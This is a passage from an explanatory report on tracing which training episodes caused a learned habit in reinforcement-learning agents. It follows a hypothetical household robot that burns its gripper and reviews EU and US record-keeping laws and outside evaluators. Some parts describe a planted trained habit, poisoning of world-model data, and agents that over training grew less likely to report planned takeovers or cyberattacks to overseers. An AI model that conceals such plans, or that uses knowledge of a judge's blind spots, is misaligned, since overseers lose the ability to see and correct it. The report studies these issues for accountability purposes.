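In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) were the first to adapt this method to agents that collect new experience as they learn. They scored each step by its effect within a single round of training. The most harmful steps tended to be those where the algorithm had misjudged whether an action was better than average. Discarding harmful steps let agents match the performance of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. However, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't clearly show what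 would have happened without a given step.

The effects of a step can also reverse later. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found steps in a moon-landing game that looked harmful at first but helped the agent in the long run. Their method follows a step's influence through later updates. To test it, they removed groups of steps from the training of two simulated walking robots, retrained the robots, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. They measured the match by rank correlation, where 1 means the method ordered the effects perfectly and 0 means it did no better than chance. Their method scored 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. This is a clear improvement, but the predictions are still weak, and the test covered two rounds of training, while the household robot had 5,000 updates.

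Nautiyal's planted habit is a harder test because the responsible answers are known. Attribution methods identified them four to five times as often as chance, but choosing the training steps with the largest weight changes, without considering QZXBT, did about as well. The methods had mostly detected that the bonus came early in training. Among the early answers, they did no better than random selection.

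Nautiyal then scored individual answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs. When Nautiyal used a new set of answers from the second model, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly above chance. Nautiyal had to generate new answers for this test because the training logs contained only hashes of the original answers. Developers who might want to use attribution later should therefore keep the text itself.

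### Which episode caused the habit?

Better methods wouldn't remove every obstacle. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask how removing an episode would change the final agent. An investigator can keep all the later episodes as they were, or let the changed agent collect new ones, as it would have done in reality.

Whether an experience appears to help or harm the final policy can depend on whether the later data is held fixed. In one of Rege's examples, a learner tries the worse of two slot machines and wins nothing. With the later data fixed, ignoring this experience appears to improve the final policy. But the loss led the learner to try the better machine next. If it had ignored the loss, it would have collected worse data and ended up with a worse policy.

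Rege proves that the log isn't enough to answer the second question in general, even if the investigator knows how the agent would have learned from every possible sequence of later episodes. The log lacks information about how the environment would have responded to a different agent.

There is an important exception. Suppose the agent affects later data only through its actions, and the investigator knows the learning rule and the probability of every action. The log can then be enough, provided it covers everything the changed agent might do. The investigator gives each recorded future the weight

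Λ = ∏<sub>s</sub> π′(a<sub>s</sub> | x<sub>s</sub>) / π(a<sub>s</sub> | x<sub>s</sub>)

where π is the original policy, π′ is the changed one, and *x* is the situation in which the agent took action *a* at step *s*. For an episode in the robot's batch 620, this product would have more than a billion factors, one for each action in the 380,000 episodes that followed. Tiny differences between the policies would make it enormous or almost zero, so the method is valid in theory but useless for a run of this size.

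The exception also doesn't apply if the environment adapts to the agent in an unknown way. For example, a task setter might give the robot fewer oven tasks once the robot seems to handle them well. Recording the task setter's version, instructions and inputs would at least let investigators rerun it.

Rege's results are less discouraging for small changes. When the learning rate is low and the policy never becomes nearly certain of an action, the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate reduces the gap to about a quarter.

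### Experience the agent never had

A habit can also come from something missing in training. In General Reasoning's safety tests, agents almost always refused to take harmful actions. But as training went on, they became less likely to report a planned takeover or cyberattack to their human overseers. The developers suspect this happened because no environment rewarded such reports, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

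A complete log can show that something never happened, but only if somebody thinks to look for it. The robot company could search its training episodes for burned grippers and find none, and it could also check whether any kitchen had a child near the oven. Nobody can check for everything that a million episodes don't contain, so the best place to start is customers' reports of what was in the room when the robot went wrong.

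A log of the million generated episodes also wouldn't show what the robot had learned earlier from video games.

### Testing the oven explanation

The robot's investigators need to know whether the habit came from the world model, the rubric or something earlier, not which single episode caused it. They could narrow this down with little effort by running the same few hundred hot-oven tests on saved checkpoints 2,399, 2,799 and 5,000.

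| First checkpoint that reaches into hot ovens | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 2,399 | The habit began before the second world-model update |
| 2,799 | The new world model was enough, because rubric 4 wasn't in use yet |
| 5,000 | Rubric 4, longer practice with the new world model, or both |

If only the final robot has the habit, the company could restart from checkpoint 2,799 and train one robot with rubric 3 and another with rubric 4. Both would need newly generated episodes, since a robot that learned to wait would then have different experiences. Generating the remaining 44% of the episodes would cost about $1.1 million per run with eight B200s per world.

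One run of each kind might mislead the investigators. In Nautiyal's experiment, three training runs with identical settings produced QZXBT in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests. Repeating both of the robot's runs three times would cost nearly $7 million for the episodes alone, so the company might prefer to repair both the ovens and the rubric without finding out which was responsible.

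## Who must keep records and who may see them

The household-robot company could test old checkpoints and watch old episodes because it had chosen to keep them. None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois would have required it to store any training episodes. These laws require summaries, safety plans and incident reports, mostly from developers of large general-purpose models. The robot company may not be such a developer, although the firms that supply its language model and world model might be.

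The table shows what a developer within each law's scope would have to disclose about generated environments.

| Law | The generator | Its prompts | The reward model | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation for authorities | In outline | In outline | In outline, as part of the training goal | "type and provenance of data and curation methodologies" |
| EU AI Act, public summary | By name | No | Only if its output counts as synthetic data | "identify the source models", in a law firm's summary |
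| California AB 2013 | No, only whether the developer generated data | No | No | "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation" |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | "assessments of catastrophic risks" |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" |
| Illinois SB 315 | To an auditor, if the audit needs it | The same | The same | "all materials reasonably necessary" |

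### What EU authorities can ask for

The EU's documentation rules apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A policy that only does household chores may not meet that definition, though the language model that wrote its prompts would. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep its technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

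The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what a model's technical documentation must include, such as where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and what training optimises for. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter document. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reproduces the list of required contents for that document, including the "type and provenance" wording in the table. Complete documentation for a model trained in generated worlds would identify the generator and describe the reward. But a developer could plausibly comply by writing that a video model had generated one million household scenes, without giving a prompt or mentioning that the video model changed twice.

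Of these rules, the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to providing a lasting record of the generator. Its standard documentation form covers the models and methods the developer used to generate synthetic data, and signatories agree to keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model's release. This commitment does not extend to the episodes the form describes.

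The public gets less information, through a summary that every developer of a general-purpose model must publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its format. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data from other AI models, name those models and describe their training origins. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary helps copyright holders find out what content a model learned from. For that purpose, a generator's origins matter, while the details of individual environments are of no use.

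It is also uncertain how much of an agent's experience counts as synthetic data. A stored collection of generated videos clearly does, but it is harder to classify a world that exists for two minutes while an agent acts in it and that nobody saves.

### Logs that begin after training

The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but mainly of their operation. Article 12 requires these systems to allow events to be recorded automatically "over the lifetime of the system", to help identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months. If the household robot counted as high-risk, its log might include every time it reached into a customer's oven but no information about the generated ovens it had practised on.

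The separate technical documentation for a high-risk system does cover training, and it includes datasheets on the training data and their provenance. This makes the voluntary datasheet format of Gebru and colleagues part of a legal duty. Like the documentation for general-purpose models, it describes the data but does not preserve them.

An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 has also postponed these duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) states that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028. The robot would probably belong to the second group.

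### California's question about synthetic data

AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the law, which lists twelve items for the summary. The last is whether the developer used synthetic data generation, and the developer may choose whether to explain why it needed the data. A company that trained an agent in a million generated worlds could therefore answer this item with only "yes".

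Even that answer depends on the law's definition of synthetic data generation, a process in which "seed data are used to create artificial data" with some of the same statistical characteristics. Seed data here means examples to imitate, not the seed of a random number generator. The 4,000 environments that the Qwen Team made by varying real work sessions fit the definition well. A kitchen generated from a text prompt fits only if the videos that trained the world model count as seed data. POET's obstacle courses barely fit, because they began as flat ground and changed through random mutation.

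The law allows estimated figures for "dynamic datasets", so a developer could give a rough count of episodes. But Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law neither defines "high-level" summary nor provides a compliance mechanism. An investigator would learn little from a compliant summary.

### Safety laws for the largest developers

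California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their wording. They apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for reinforcement learning, and put most of the duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Generating the household robot's episodes took 267,000 accelerator-hours, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at a B200's full 16-bit speed, which is 2% of the threshold. It is unclear from the laws' definition whether running a world model counts as training.

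These laws count the computing used for reinforcement learning, but their disclosure lists don't cover what the agent experienced during that training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a large developer to add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. A report of a serious incident must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. None of these items would include a generator, a prompt or a rubric.

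SB 53 requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to "retain the unredacted information for five years". This duty covers only information that was in the document, so it doesn't stop a developer from deleting a trajectory that was never included in one.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same retention rule and nearly the same lists. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendments on 27 March and that they take effect on 1 January 2027. The act also gives a new office power to add reporting requirements, such as requiring information after a serious incident, so the office could start asking for provenance records without a new law. If it asked only after incidents, it would get only the records developers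 had happened to keep.

Illinois grants the broadest access. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor is entitled to everything "reasonably necessary" for this check.

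An auditor's right to see generated environments may depend on what the developer has promised. If the developer's framework commits it to reviewing a sample of these environments for dangerous flaws, the auditor needs the sample and the records behind it. A developer whose framework doesn't mention environments can argue that the auditor doesn't need access to them. That gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. But the auditor must also assess internal controls, which could justify looking at how the developer tracks its training.

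Developers may also make auditors work on site and forbid them to copy material or take notes. An auditor can still read a changelog under those limits, but they are a serious obstacle to repeating a training update, because the auditor would have to run the calculation on the audited company's own computers.

### Is the learned environment valid?

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a July 2026 policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), argues that a world model can comply with rules on content and rules on action and still teach a robot to burn its gripper. Content rules cover whether a model's output is accurate or harmful, and a picture of a kitchen is neither false nor offensive. Action rules cover what a system may do and who has to approve it, but a world model only generates images. The brief compares a world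 model's mistakes to counterfeits because they can look perfect, and any robot trained in the generated world can learn them.

They propose that regulators also ask whether the learned environment matches reality closely enough for its intended use. Testing in the world model used for training can't establish this. In their example, a world model understates how easily cars skid in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast, but still scores well when tested in that model.

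The laws above support their case. The EU's public summary could name the robot's world model without revealing that hot ovens look cold in it. But product safety rules can apply to a finished robot wherever it was trained, and Zhang and colleagues want those rules to keep requiring field tests until better methods exist. A good field test with hot ovens would catch the robot's habit even if nobody had checked the world model. The gap in the law matters less for catching the habit than for finding its cause and warning other companies that use the same generator.

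Proposals include having evaluators independent of the developer set the test conditions, and letting public agencies examine any vendor's simulation they rely on. Physical systems would also keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, what state of the world they inferred and what they did. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* adds to this record the versions of the model and simulator, the decisions of safety software and any human interventions.

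For the household robot, such a record might show that the camera detected an oven, the robot classified it as cool, and the gripper then reached in. Investigators could use the simulator version as a starting point in the lineage graph. Neither proposal extends the record to individual training episodes, so they could trace the robot's training no further than "version 3" unless the company had kept more records.

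Zhang and colleagues consider rigid rules premature while the technology is changing so fast. They disclose that one author, Fei-Fei Li, runs the world-model company World Labs and that the institute has received money from Nvidia and Google.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some outsiders now have more access than any of these laws gives them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to admit embedded evaluators who would assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic also uses SecureBio as an evaluator and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It gives commercial sensitivity as a reason for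 not publishing information about computing and training, and offers evaluators access instead.

Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

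Access on the same terms as Anthropic's risk teams is broad, but it lets METR read the episodes from a reinforcement learning run only if Anthropic keeps them and those teams can open them. The redaction category for architecture could also matter if a flaw came from the design of a world model.

Earlier access focused on models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Such statements are useful because readers can't otherwise tell a harmless redaction from a damaging one.

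SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. The last point matters most for training records, because a company has the most reason to withdraw access when its records look bad. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right of access but a narrower task than METR's.

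Another weakness is that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company itself considers pooled or government funding better.

### Reasons to keep logs closed

The strongest commercial objection to opening a log is that provenance records reveal far more than a summary does. The recipes for the robot's million episodes take up only 25 GB, and a rival with access to the same world model could use them to regenerate the episodes for about $2.5 million, without repeating the months of work that went into the prompts and the rubric.

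Elon Musk's company xAI has made a similar argument against even AB 2013's short summaries. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that this was not a ruling that the law is constitutional. The judge found the trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published their summaries, as Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. An appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in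 *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

A company fighting an order to publish its recipes could be much more specific than xAI was by pointing to a particular rubric and showing what it cost to develop. That is a good reason not to publish the full log, but a weak reason to refuse an on-site auditor or selective disclosure from a committed record.

A generated kitchen poses less privacy risk than recordings of real homes because most of the people in it don't exist. But a company might start its worlds from customers' photographs, or base its tasks on real work sessions, as the Qwen Team did. Zhang and colleagues warn that models trained on sensor data from homes can also infer routines and relationships that nobody labelled. They suggest that after validating a simulator, developers keep raw sensor data only for validation and delete what they don't need. Deletion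 could make later investigations harder. If the generated ovens turned out to look cold, for example, investigators would want to know whether the original footage contained hot ones. Developers could preserve part of the answer by recording a count of what the footage showed before deleting it.

Security is the best reason to restrict a log even among a company's own staff. An agent trained to find software flaws leaves working attacks in its trajectories, and a list of bad behaviour that scored highly shows what the judge fails to detect. Stanford Law School also warns that attackers may poison the data behind a learned environment, and detailed records could show them where to try. Deleting the log would remove these risks, but the company could then no longer find out whether such an attack had already happened.

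### Reasons to let others in

Outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss. For example, Apon and colleagues could find the errors in the navigation model's test code only because the code was public. A few assessors, even skilled ones, can't look for everything that thousands of outside researchers might think of.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends AB 2013 on broader grounds, arguing that large technology companies control what anyone can know about systems that are becoming part of daily life. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, also supports the state.

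This is a strong case for publishing what an environment card would contain, such as the generator's versions, the mix of scenes and the known flaws. The case for publishing the episodes themselves is weaker, because most people couldn't do much with 33,000 hours of robot video, and a researcher with a specific question could apply for access to part of it.

### Records as evidence in court

Fear of lawsuits is a reason not to keep a log at all, while trade secrets and security are mainly reasons not to share one. The household robot's changelog shows that the team never checked a kitchen after the March update. That may have been a reasonable choice at the time, but it would sound careless in court after a child had been burned. Engineers who expect a lawyer to read their notes may write fewer of them, which leaves less information for everyone.

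The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose, so this rule on its own would give companies a reason to keep fewer records.

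The directive also requires courts to presume a defect when one is likely but too technically complex for the injured person to prove without excessive difficulty. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption, and a company without training records would have little evidence to do so.

A company can also use records to show that it was not at fault or that others share the blame. If the robot company rented its world model and the provider had replaced it without notice, daily test prompts and saved videos might be the only evidence of the change. Zhang and colleagues want physical systems to keep records partly so that courts can divide responsibility among developers, operators and others. The state laws excuse a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and notes made at the time are the natural way to show both.

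A legal duty to keep records would remove the advantage of having none, because developers without a log would be breaking the law. Illinois already sets a sensible retention period for one document, the full audit report, which developers must keep for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. If the household robot stayed in use for five years, the same rule would require storing its videos for ten, and archive storage would cost about $10,000.
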